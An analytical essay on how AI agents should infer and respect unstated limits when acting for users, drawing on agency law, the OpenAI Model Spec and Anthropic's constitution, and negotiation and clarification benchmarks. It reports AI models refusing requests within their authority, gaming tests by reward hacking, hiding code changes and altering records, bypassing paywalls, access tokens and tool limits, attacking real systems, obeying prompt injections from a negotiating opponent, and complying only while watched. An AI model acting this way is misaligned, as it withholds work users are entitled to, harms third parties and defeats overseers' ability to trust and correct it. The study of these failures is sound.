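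Strict obedience has drawbacks even when the law is clear. People resent perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and legislators may not have expected anyone to apply every rule to every case. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which has some rules that would suddenly matter if software applied them automatically. An agent that refuses to plan a delivery route that relies on double-parking is less oppressive than a camera that fines every offender, because the driver can still double-park. That difference will shrink as agents take over more of the work.

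Agents can also refuse too much, which annoys users without making anyone safer. The workshop proceedings describe a model that learns, without instruction, that men are more likely to commit violent crimes. It then refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman, and may break discrimination law in trying to prevent a crime.

### Letter, purpose and state of mind

If a law forbids debt collectors to telephone people after nine at night, an agent that read it literally could still send them voice messages at midnight, while one that followed its purpose would wait until morning. Hernandez Delgado argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that both approaches fail. Literal reading encourages an agent to find the closest thing the law does not forbid. Purposive reading requires moral and social judgement, so following the law "collapses back into value alignment", the task of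 giving machines good values.

Her objection to literal reading is sound, and *Law-Following AI* itself lists the exploitation of loopholes as an unsolved problem. But working out why legislators passed a rule is different from deciding what would be good. An agent can recognise that a tariff exists to protect sugar growers, and respect that purpose, even if its developers consider the tariff foolish. However, a rule's purpose is often disputed, and then somebody has to choose an interpretation. The workshop proceedings treat the method of interpretation as a choice developers must make explicitly. The developers' choice could affect more people than any one judge's preference does.

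Hernandez Delgado also doubts that law is easier to instil than other limits. Some models behave better when they detect signs of a test, so an agent might obey the law only while someone is watching, which she calls "performative compliance". She therefore wants monitoring to continue after release. The risk of performative compliance is a good reason not to trust a certificate issued before release, but it doesn't favour moral values over law, since an agent could fake those too.

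Many laws also depend on a person's state of mind. Fraud generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was. *Law-Following AI* suggests that courts could infer an agent's knowledge from the information it received, or from the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Lawmakers could instead drop the requirement and forbid an agent to make false statements when it is trying to obtain someone else's property. They could then ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm, to avoid condemning an agent that innocently repeated its user's mistake about a date.

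Workshop participants split evenly on whether to judge humans by their actual inner states or by the states that best explain their behaviour. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the behavioural approach. In the invented bereavement, the agent writes that the traveller's brother died on Tuesday and asks for $600, though the traveller's files mention no such death. The behavioural approach is enough for a court to call that a lie without first deciding whether software has a mind.

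### Owing loyalty to several people at once

Workshop participants also discussed replacing the simple rule that an agent must obey the law with a wider kind of loyalty. O'Keefe and colleagues write that an AI agent could owe fiduciary duties to many parties, perhaps including "the general public" or even "the Constitution", and would have to balance them. This is more realistic than assuming one user gives all the orders, because an agent at work may answer to an employee, her company and the software's developer. Wider duties might also prevent harms that no law forbids.

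Balancing several loyalties would be difficult. If the traveller's agent also owed loyalty to the airline, it might decide that her uncertain claim did not justify the time a clerk would spend on it, and she would no longer have a representative. Lawyers owe duties to both their clients and the courts, but they have rules about which duty prevails. A lawyer may not lie to the judge for her client, though she generally need not volunteer facts that hurt him. An agent with several loyalties would need similar rules, and many of them would resemble laws that a law-following agent already obeys.

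### What the user wants, what the law allows and what is right

AI researchers call an agent *intent-aligned* if it reliably does what its principal intends. A *value-aligned* agent also observes moral limits that the principal cannot remove. A law-following agent does what its principal intends within limits set by the law. If the traveller ordered a forged certificate, an agent that was only intent-aligned would send it, and the other two would refuse. If she ordered forty polite messages a day to wear the clerk down, the law-following agent would probably send them, while a value-aligned agent might tell her that the clerk deserved better treatment.

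At present, the developer usually chooses an AI agent's moral limits. In early 2024, after Google had tried to make Gemini's images more diverse, Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused AI companies of imposing their politics. *Law-Following AI* argues that law is a more legitimate source of limits because citizens of a democracy have some influence over it. People also broadly agree on where to find the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means, whereas ethics has no equivalent authority. The article accepts that law will not always be enough and does not rule out moral reasoning by agents.

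An elected legislature can pass a terrible law. In 1850 the US Congress made it a crime to hide someone who had escaped from slavery. An agent that obeyed federal law would have refused to help a family in Ohio find a safe house for a fugitive. *Law-Following AI* recognises that autocracies could use obedient agents for repression, but Congress was elected, although the people this law harmed most could not vote. Requiring agents to obey only the most basic laws would not have solved the problem, because property law was itself part of the injustice.

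Developers could at least ensure that agents refuse without reporting anyone, which would leave the family free to act without them. The family might lose that freedom if governments also used AI to enforce the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that software able to detect and punish every minor offence could crush civil disobedience and penalise people before they could challenge a law in court. Refusal is already a problem on a smaller scale. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, report that language models with safety training routinely refuse to help users get round rules, even unjust or absurd ones. Philosophy of Computing's summary of the study, also titled *Blind Refusal*, concludes that models need moral character as well as obedience.

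The law also permits some serious harms. Kolt describes how billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are individually harmless but collectively destructive. For example, every patient's agent might book appointments at five clinics and cancel four of them that morning. If no law forbade this, each patient would gain a little convenience, but clinics would soon be fully booked and mostly empty, and people without agents would be unable to get an appointment. Legislators would have had no reason to ban the practice when few patients would bother with it. A reader of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, a 2022 post from the series in which O'Keefe first presented the idea of law-following AI, argued more generally that laws are written for the technology of their time, and asked how well Roman law would work today.

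Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal compliance a lower bound, necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. The law also leaves a gap in the refund case. Criminal law would probably not stop the agent from telling the airline about the traveller's illness, and the duty of confidentiality that binds human agents may not bind software. An agent that checked only whether the disclosure was a crime could reveal her illness even though her messages showed that she wanted to keep it secret.

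## What are AI agents told about unstated limits, and do they respect them?

If criminal law would not stop the agent from telling the airline about the traveller's illness, the restraint has to come from elsewhere, which for most AI agents means their training. The companies behind the leading models publish documents describing the behaviour they train for. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

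On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice, so the version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is still a good guide to most of the rules.

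### How a model should read silence

Under the 2025 Spec, a model has to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and may use the user's history to do so. This is close to section 2.02 of the Restatement and to DeMott's loyal interpretation, but the model should also consider the plausible goals of third parties and of OpenAI, whereas DeMott's agent interprets instructions only on the principal's behalf.

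The same passage forbids a model to pursue goals "in ways that aren't directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say to him but may not message him itself. The nephew who guessed that his aunt would be happier without her piano was in the same position. Taken literally, the wording allows less than implied authority does. The instruction "recover the $600" doesn't logically dictate an email quoting the airline's conditions of carriage, yet an agent that refused to send one would be useless. The passage is better read as a ban on taking up new projects than on using ordinary means.

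Under the 2025 Spec, a model with little evidence about a user should assume that her goals and preferences are like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This resembles the reasonable-person version of the best-interests standard, but it is only a default, so the traveller's remark that she will not fly with this airline again overrides it.

The 2025 version also had models assume, absent evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness and truth. That would have mattered for the forty polite messages a day, because a model that assumed its user was mildly kind would not have inferred that she wanted them. Mowshowitz reports, with regret, that the 2026 revision removed language about kindness and about loving humanity. But the revision added a default of following relevant social norms, which might lead to the same result.

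The new text is clearest about the difference between predicting a wish and obeying a decision. Mowshowitz quotes its example of a user who is about to send an angry email that she may later regret. The model may point this out and help her think again, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. OpenAI thus lets the model raise a question based on what the user would endorse on reflection, but leaves the answer to her. This rules out using either substituted judgment or best interests to override a user who can speak.

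Another new part of the Spec covers memories and earlier conversations. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows about a user but should not overgeneralise from it, let it override the details of her request, or reveal private information. An agent that found her illness mentioned in five old complaints, and concluded that she doesn't mind companies knowing about it, would break at least two of those rules.

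### Scope and side effects

For longer tasks, OpenAI's 2025 text requires the model and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user wants to travel to London for meetings near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the model proposes non-stop flights, three nights in a nearby hotel, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations, and asks the user to confirm them. Once the user approves, these terms work like a short power of attorney drafted by the agent.

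The model may not leave this scope even when that seems to be in the user's best interest, but it may ask her to widen it. OpenAI has chosen a rather strict form of actual authority over best interests. Under this rule, DeMott's patrol would have to leave the unguarded enemy general alone until its commander gave permission by radio.

A user who sets only a budget and a deadline has specified little about which means are acceptable. The London plan, for example, does not settle whether the model may claim a corporate discount the user isn't entitled to. The Spec covers part of this gap by listing deception among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation. The model therefore can't treat the user's silence as permission to lie, which is similar to the Restatement's presumption about crimes and torts.

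Even within the agreed scope, a model should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's list of side effects includes sending emails and making web requests that contain sensitive data. In one example, a user gives her social security number while asking about a tax credit, and the model finds a page that recommends submitting the number to check whether she qualifies. The model should look for a more legitimate source. The airline email would need similar care, because disclosing a diagnosis to the clerk cannot be undone.

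According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 2026 revision moved the rule about side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override. This seems right for effects on the user herself, because she is entitled to waive those limits. But the 2025 rule also covered disruption to people who are not users, whose protection she has no right to give up. If the traveller tells the agent not to worry about bothering anybody, some other rule now has to protect the clerk.

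### Law, rank and the unseen principal

OpenAI puts *root* rules at the top of its hierarchy, and no business or user can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or breaking the law. Mowshowitz notes that the revision puts more emphasis on obeying applicable law and protecting private information. The emphasis on law resembles the proposal for law-following AI. OpenAI also forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, so a model should refuse an illegal task without reporting the person who asked for it. The company itself monitors for misuse and may, after human review, refer imminent threats of serious harm to the police.

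*Developers*, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, rank below OpenAI and above users. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop called Acme instructs its assistant not to bring up other stores. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant should steer her back to Acme's. Users usually cannot see such instructions. In agency terms, the developer is often the principal and the user is closer to a customer, even if the user thinks otherwise.

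This matters to the traveller if she reaches her agent through a travel company. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI, so the agent may not push her towards a paid ChatGPT plan she doesn't need. That ban doesn't clearly cover a travel company that tells the agent to favour a partner airline's vouchers. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because those who restrict users too much will lose business in an open market. But such competition works poorly when the user never finds out about the deal.

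She would also have trouble suing over it. In *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), Greenwood surveys the April 2026 consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the four companies accepted duties of loyalty, and all put much of the risk of relying on the product on the user. OpenAI goes further in its agreement for business customers, stating that the parties "are not legal partners or agents". So a company can train a model to behave like a faithful agent without promising anyone that it will.

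### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two companies take similar positions on unstated wishes, however. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that users would not think to mention. For instance, a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug presumably does not want the program rewritten in another language.

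The constitution differs more on the means an agent may use. It suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do, then adjust for the differences between Claude's position and a human's. Such a professional stays within what the principal has authorised, handles entrusted information responsibly, and does not deceive or harm third parties on the principal's behalf. That rules out the invented bereavement, even if the traveller wants it. This standard is closer to the American Bar Association's rule for lawyers than to the Restatement, because it restrains the agent directly instead of only excusing it from obeying.

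Anthropic also treats conscience as a safeguard for cases where the law permits something terrible. Such a model might have helped the family in Ohio who wanted to shelter a fugitive from slavery. But much then depends on the model's idea of a decent professional, which it gets from Anthropic's training and which users cannot inspect.

The constitution calls business customers *operators*. Claude should treat their instructions roughly like those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unexplained one if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. A travel company could stop Claude from discussing rival airlines, but could not have it deceive a traveller about money she is owed. This limit resembles the part of a fiduciary's duty that Laby thinks no contract can remove.

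### Failing to infer a limit and failing to honour it

These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 80 per cent for o3, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the more recent GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The tests cover everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so the scores do not show how often a model crosses a limit that matters, or why.

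Suppose the traveller wants her illness kept private, but an agent tells the airline about it. The agent may have failed to *infer* this limit from the messages it had read. Or it may have failed to *honour* the limit, disclosing the illness even though it would have said, if asked, that she wanted it kept private.

Several kinds of evidence help to tell these apart. If the instructions stated the limit, the agent didn't have to infer it. The limit may also appear in the model's written reasoning. A researcher can ask the model afterwards, or check whether it tried to hide what it did. None of this shows defiance, because a model can lose track of an instruction it knows about, just as a friend who knows a party is a surprise can still blurt it out.

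### Agents that negotiate for someone

The test closest to the refund case is SovereignNegotiation-Bench, described in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026). It has 252 situations in which a model negotiates on a person's behalf with a refund desk, a landlord, an insurer or another private individual. Each situation has seven versions, and in each the other side uses a different tactic, such as false urgency or a claim that an offer is final, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

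The model receives a price it may accept without asking, a price it must never go below, and a memory containing about five sensitive facts on average. In 28 per cent of situations, the model needs the principal's consent to share some documents. The model has ten turns and can use one to ask its principal a question. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal tightens the price limit partway through, so a deal that was acceptable at the start no longer is.

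Liu counts an episode as a *faithful success* if the model reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A simple hand-written program achieved faithful success in 92 per cent of test scenarios, while seventeen openly available language models achieved it in between 6 and 75 per cent. The models breached at least one duty in 48 per cent of the agreements they reached. A company that judged its refund agent by the number of refunds it won would miss such breaches.

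When the hand-written program added one sentence revealing its principal's limit, her share of the available gain fell from 70 per cent to nothing. A traveller who would settle for $400, facing an airline willing to pay up to $550, would get $400 instead of $505. Liu's simulated opponents exploit such slips more fully than current language models do, so real losses might be smaller.

The breaches have different causes. In 2 to 23 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, the agent made a deal or shared a protected document without the approval it needed. The instructions had stated the approval rules, so the agent failed to honour a limit it had been given. The models also revealed the principal's lowest acceptable price in 2 to 80 per cent of episodes. This is harder to classify, because a model told never to accept less than $400 may not infer that it should keep the figure from the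 other side.

For sensitive facts, the design mixes the two failures. In 47 per cent of situations, the instructions forbid the model to mention one particular fact that it might otherwise use. In the rest, the model has to work out that it should not disclose, for example, a diagnosis or a bank balance to the other side. A leak despite an explicit ban is a failure to honour the limit, but a leak without one could also mean that the model did not recognise the limit. Comparing the two groups would show how much an explicit ban reduces leaks.

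Some opponents hid an instruction in their messages, for example to reveal the user's identity details or to accept at once. Models complied in 5 to 57 per cent of these episodes. An agent's authority comes from what the principal communicates, and the Model Spec likewise gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool results. A model that obeys the other side has mistaken that side's wishes for its principal's, which is closest to a failure of inference. But where the instruction led the model to skip an approval that its principal had required, it also crossed a stated limit.

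Liu tested open-weight models and turned off extended reasoning where it was optional. The strongest commercial models may do better, and the tested models might make fewer mistakes with extended reasoning on.

In Greenwood's tests, the agent made the opposite mistake. The tests covered 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios and used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, under a contract that spelled out duties of loyalty, care and obedience. A file listed the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. The agent passed every check on whether it gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction. It also never let a seller's payments influence its choice, although only three scenarios tested this.

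A second language model judged whether each response met the duties as a whole, and passed the responses in all 7 business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. The main failure was that the agent refused requests within its authority, citing concerns about authorisation that the scenario gave no reason to raise. This is also a failure of inference, because the agent inferred a limit that did not exist. An agent that asked the traveller's permission before quoting the airline's published rules would make the same mistake. Because the contract stated the duties, the good results show that a model can follow limits it has read, but are weak evidence that it can infer others.

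### When the score rewards the wrong means

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found clearer evidence of models crossing limits they could state. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 and other models sometimes raised their scores on programming and research tasks by interfering with how the tests measured their work. When researchers asked o3 ten times whether this kind of solution matched what the user had intended, it answered no every time.

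This is a failure to honour a limit, although the limit may have played no part in the model's reasoning while it was working. Its correct answer to a direct question proves only that it could identify the limit. People also do things in pursuit of a bonus that they would condemn at once if asked. Either way, the user would gain nothing by telling o3 more about her wishes, since it already had the right answer.

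A refund company could unintentionally teach an agent to cross limits in the same way. If the company rewarded the agent during training for the money it recovered, and nobody recorded disclosures of private information, the agent would learn to mention the illness whenever doing so helped get a refund. It might still describe the traveller's wish for privacy correctly.

In Anthropic's 2026 case studies, models went against a user's instructions to pursue their own aims, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. They altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was acting on their behalf. These are mostly failures to honour a limit. The hidden change is especially strong evidence of this, because an agent has little reason to hide something it thinks the user approved. Case studies show that such failures can happen but not how common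 they are, and Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail scenarios it had published earlier.

### Forms, fees and access tokens

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude on real websites. The model used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, accessed data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the known cases had had minimal effect. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal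 evaluations.

Submitting the sensitive form could be a failure of either kind. The model may not have worked out that it should leave the form alone. It may have thought the site was part of an exercise, and so misjudged its situation even if it understood the rule. Or it may have recognised that the form would reach real people and submitted it anyway. We can't tell from the outcome alone which of these happened.

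The fee and the access token are easier to interpret. A charge for data is an explicit limit, and a model that looks for another way in has already encountered it. It is therefore more likely that the model failed to honour the limit, although a model trained to solve technical problems may have seen the barrier as just another one to solve. The same applies to the limits on Claude's reading tool, except that Anthropic set those itself. The website's fee also protects the site's owner, so neither Anthropic nor a user could have waived it.

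Both companies' rules cover such cases. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. Anthropic's constitution warns Claude against deciding too easily that a safeguard does not apply, and says it is better to report honestly that it could not finish the task. In these cases, Claude's training did not make it follow this guidance.

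### The exercise that was real

Anthropic found more serious incidents in the summer of 2026, when Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

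These facts alone don't show that the models ignored a limit. They had instructions to attack and a false assurance that nobody could be hurt. They may have been mistaken about the situation, like a locksmith who breaks into a house because his client wrongly assured him that it was a film set.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations. It altered the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then checked what Claude Mythos 5 did next. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. The false assurance explains less here, and the behaviour looks more like a failure to respect a limit. The example is still imperfect because the model had only become less sure that the exercise was harmless, and its task still called for an attack.

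More reassuringly, the same assessment reports that the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never attempted to hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents still show why the current Model Spec tells models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. A model that does this doesn't have to guess correctly whether it is in a simulation.

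### Why better guessing is not enough

Substituted judgment, best interests and loyal interpretation help an agent work out where a limit lies. They can correct an agent that mistakes a diagnosis for an ordinary detail, or one that asks permission to quote an airline's rules. They don't help when an agent already knows the limit and crosses it anyway. o3 applied DeMott's benchmark accurately when it said that users would not want what it had done.

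Suppose an agent handles 100 refund claims, each with one unstated limit. It recognises the limit in 80 of them and honours 90% of the limits it recognises. It therefore respects 72 limits and crosses 28, including 20 it did not recognise and 8 it did. If a better standard let it recognise all 100 and it honoured them at the same rate, it would still cross 10. Preventing those failures would need a different remedy, such as training that does not reward using forbidden means, or software that stops the agent from sending certain documents.

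Repeating the rule may not help much either. Liu tried a change to the prompt and a check built into the surrounding code on only one model, and neither raised faithful success substantially. Other models may respond better, and GPT-4o-mini did well in Greenwood's tests when it had a contract to follow.

Better inference of unstated limits also creates a risk when an agent does not reliably honour them. To hide a disclosure from the traveller, an agent has to predict that she would object to it. The better it predicts her objections, the more accurately it can choose what to leave out when she asks in the morning how the claim is going.

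## How could an agent decide whether to act, ask or refuse?

An agent that can predict the traveller's objections could also use its predictions to decide when to consult her. The rules for agents, surrogates and fiduciaries suggest a procedure with three steps:

1. Rule out any means that would breach a limit owed to others, such as deceiving the airline, and refuse to use it even if the principal asks.
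2. For each remaining means, estimate how likely she is to object, and how much she would lose if the agent used it against her wishes.
3. Use the means, ask her about it or refrain, whichever is best for her on average.

The first step has to come before any weighing of gains and losses, or the agent would be an AI henchman.

### What an answer is worth

Revealing the illness passes the first step, because the limit protects only the traveller. Suppose that mentioning it raises her chance of recovering the $600 from 50 to 90 per cent, which is worth $240 on average. If she would object, the disclosure leaves her $1,000 worse off after counting any refund. Answering a question costs her $5 in time and annoyance. All these figures are illustrative, and the $1,000 is the least certain, since embarrassment has no market price.

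Let q be the probability that she would object. Compared with leaving the illness out, which is worth nothing either way:

- revealing it without asking is worth 240(1 − q) − 1,000q;
- asking first is worth 240(1 − q) − 5, because the agent reveals the illness only if she agrees.

Revealing it without asking is better than leaving it out only when q is below about 19 per cent. Asking first is better than revealing it without asking when 1,000q is more than 5, which means q is above 0.5 per cent. Skipping the question therefore makes sense only if the agent is more than 99.5 per cent sure she would agree.

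If the agent expects her to agree but is only as accurate as the human surrogates, who were right 68 per cent of the time, q is 32 per cent. Revealing the illness without asking her then loses her about $157 on average, while asking gains her about $158.

Interrupting her may cost more than $5, for instance if she is in the middle of a job interview. This table shows the average value of each choice in dollars:

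| Chance that she would object | Reveal without asking | Ask, at a cost of $5 | Ask, at a cost of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 236 | 234 | 139 |
| 5% | 178 | 223 | 128 |
| 32% | −157 | 158 | 63 |
| 70% | −628 | 67 | −28 |

If a question costs $100, asking her is better than revealing the illness without asking only if q is above 10 per cent. If q is above about 58 per cent, the agent should leave the illness out without asking her.

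This table excludes the invented bereavement because the traveller can consent to the agent disclosing her private information, but her consent doesn't make it acceptable to lie to the airline. The agent may still ask her about the facts. If her messages hint at a death in the family and she confirms that her brother died last week, the claim is true, and the agent only has to find out whether she minds telling the airline.

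### From calendars to assistance games

Computer scientists have worked on this choice since at least 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program called LookOut. The program read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in the appointment, depending on that probability. The paper assigns a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the user wanted help and whether the program gave it. The program should act once the probability is high enough that acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing. In the refund case, that threshold is an 81 per cent chance that the traveller would agree.

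LookOut had to guess one thing its user wanted, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated a person's whole objective as unknown. It modelled a human and a robot as players in what researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both do well only if the human's objective is met, but only the human knows that objective, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it.

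In one example, a woman and her robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She makes two items first, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples. The robot may then conclude that she greatly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth $50. A traveller who adds "I'd rather lose the money than make a fuss" to her instructions is teaching her agent her preferences in much the same way.

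*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that could bypass human oversight. If the human is fairly rational and the robot is unsure what she wants, the robot has a reason to let her switch it off. Likewise, in the refund example, if asking cost nothing, it would be worth 1,000q dollars more than revealing the illness unasked. This advantage disappears only if the agent is certain that the principal agrees.

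*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses how to interpret a badly stated objective. It proposes treating the objective as evidence of what the person wants, interpreted in the setting she had in mind. In its example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt and tells it to prefer dirt, without mentioning lava because she never expected any. She would have written the same instructions whether she hated lava or didn't care about it, so a robot that meets lava should stay unsure what she wants and go round. Similarly, a traveller who pictured her agent arguing from the airline's rules would have written "recover the $600" whether or not she minded revealing her illness. Her instruction is therefore very weak evidence that she doesn't mind.

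Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, had a robot infer a person's preferences from her surroundings. If someone has been walking around a room and its vase is still intact, she probably took care not to break it, so the robot could infer that it should avoid the vase too. It could also infer that she wanted a toy train to keep running, and put in a fresh battery, which robots that simply avoided changing things would not do. But when the vase stood far from anywhere she would have walked, the robot could not tell whether she cared about it, and broke it. Similarly, if the traveller has complained to companies for ten years without mentioning her illness, an agent can infer that she probably prefers not to mention it. The agent cannot infer this if she fell ill only last month, because she had no illness to mention in the earlier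 letters.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this work to law by comparing an AI system's objective to a contract that cannot cover every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that the contract does not mention, because law and custom imply a term that the worker should avoid damaging it. The right action still depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, delivering them quickly matters more than protecting the vase.

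They also argue that learning a community's rules is a different research task from learning one person's preferences. This is a good reason to keep the first two steps of the procedure separate, since knowing more about the traveller would not tell the agent what it owes the airline. They often describe the worker as predicting what the community will punish, which could be misread as permission for any lie that nobody discovers. Adam Smith's idea of judging one's own conduct as an impartial spectator would, which they also mention, is safer. The agent should consider how people would judge the act if they knew about it.

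For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny artificial worlds. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A simulated player finished about 71 per cent of a house in 200 actions alone, and about 80 per cent in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player broke off a block, the assistant lowered the rest of the wall.

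*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to language models. Its method generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates her answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated kitchen, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did about six points worse than the new method, so how an assistant uses the answers matters too.

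In a separate question-answering test, the method produced fewer questions to users when they could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Asking less is efficient for a trivia question, but not for a disclosure that can't be taken back. Both tests used simulated users, and real people may give vaguer answers or none.

### Do agents ask about limits?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests. It tested five language models on 48 computer tasks, running each model in four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and context). It blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the constraints, for a total of 20,160 runs.

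With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0 per cent of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions omitted the constraints, the agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs but obeyed the constraints in only 4.7 per cent, and they never did both in the same run.

The 4.7 per cent compliance rate partly reflects the test's design. Huang and colleagues removed restrictions from the instructions, still held the agents to them, and supplied tools for breaking them. A careful person might have guessed some of these restrictions but not others. Still, an agent that cannot guess a rule can ask whether there is one, and these agents rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question had received a full answer, compliance would have risen only to 9.4 per cent. The agents were much readier to ask about a missing goal than about missing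 restrictions. When the goal was missing, full answers would have raised the share of successful runs from 12.5 to an estimated 36.6 per cent.

How often the agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise recommends harnesses with a dedicated tool for asking the user. It also found that coding agents tended to act on vague instructions and barely responded to how much damage their actions might do. This is a serious fault, because the possible loss matters as much as the chance of an objection. If the traveller stood to lose $2,000 instead of $1,000, asking would be worthwhile at half the probability of an objection.

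Letting a model reason for longer does not necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing a better answer. *LHAW* (2026) reports that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions when instructions were incomplete.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask about a gap in their instructions from those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption is often enough in a research report, because the reader can reject it and ask for another version. It is not enough in the refund case if the traveller learns of the assumption only after the airline has her diagnosis.

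An agent can ask often and still ask at the wrong times or ask unhelpful questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time across vague and complete instructions, while agents trained with some other methods asked roughly as often but judged considerably worse. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), people's answers to models' questions rarely improved the results because many of the questions were uninformative or irrelevant.

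The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent has done a tenth of the work, while clarifying inputs stays useful until about halfway. A question about means has to come before the agent uses them.

### When the agent cannot tell what is lawful

The first step of the procedure assumes that the agent can recognise a breach, but it may not know whether writing that the traveller's family "has had a terrible month" would be fraud. If it multiplied the chance of illegality by the likely fine, it would be reasoning like the henchman. The traveller cannot settle the question either, because a principal's authority never overrides the law, as Riedl and Desai note.

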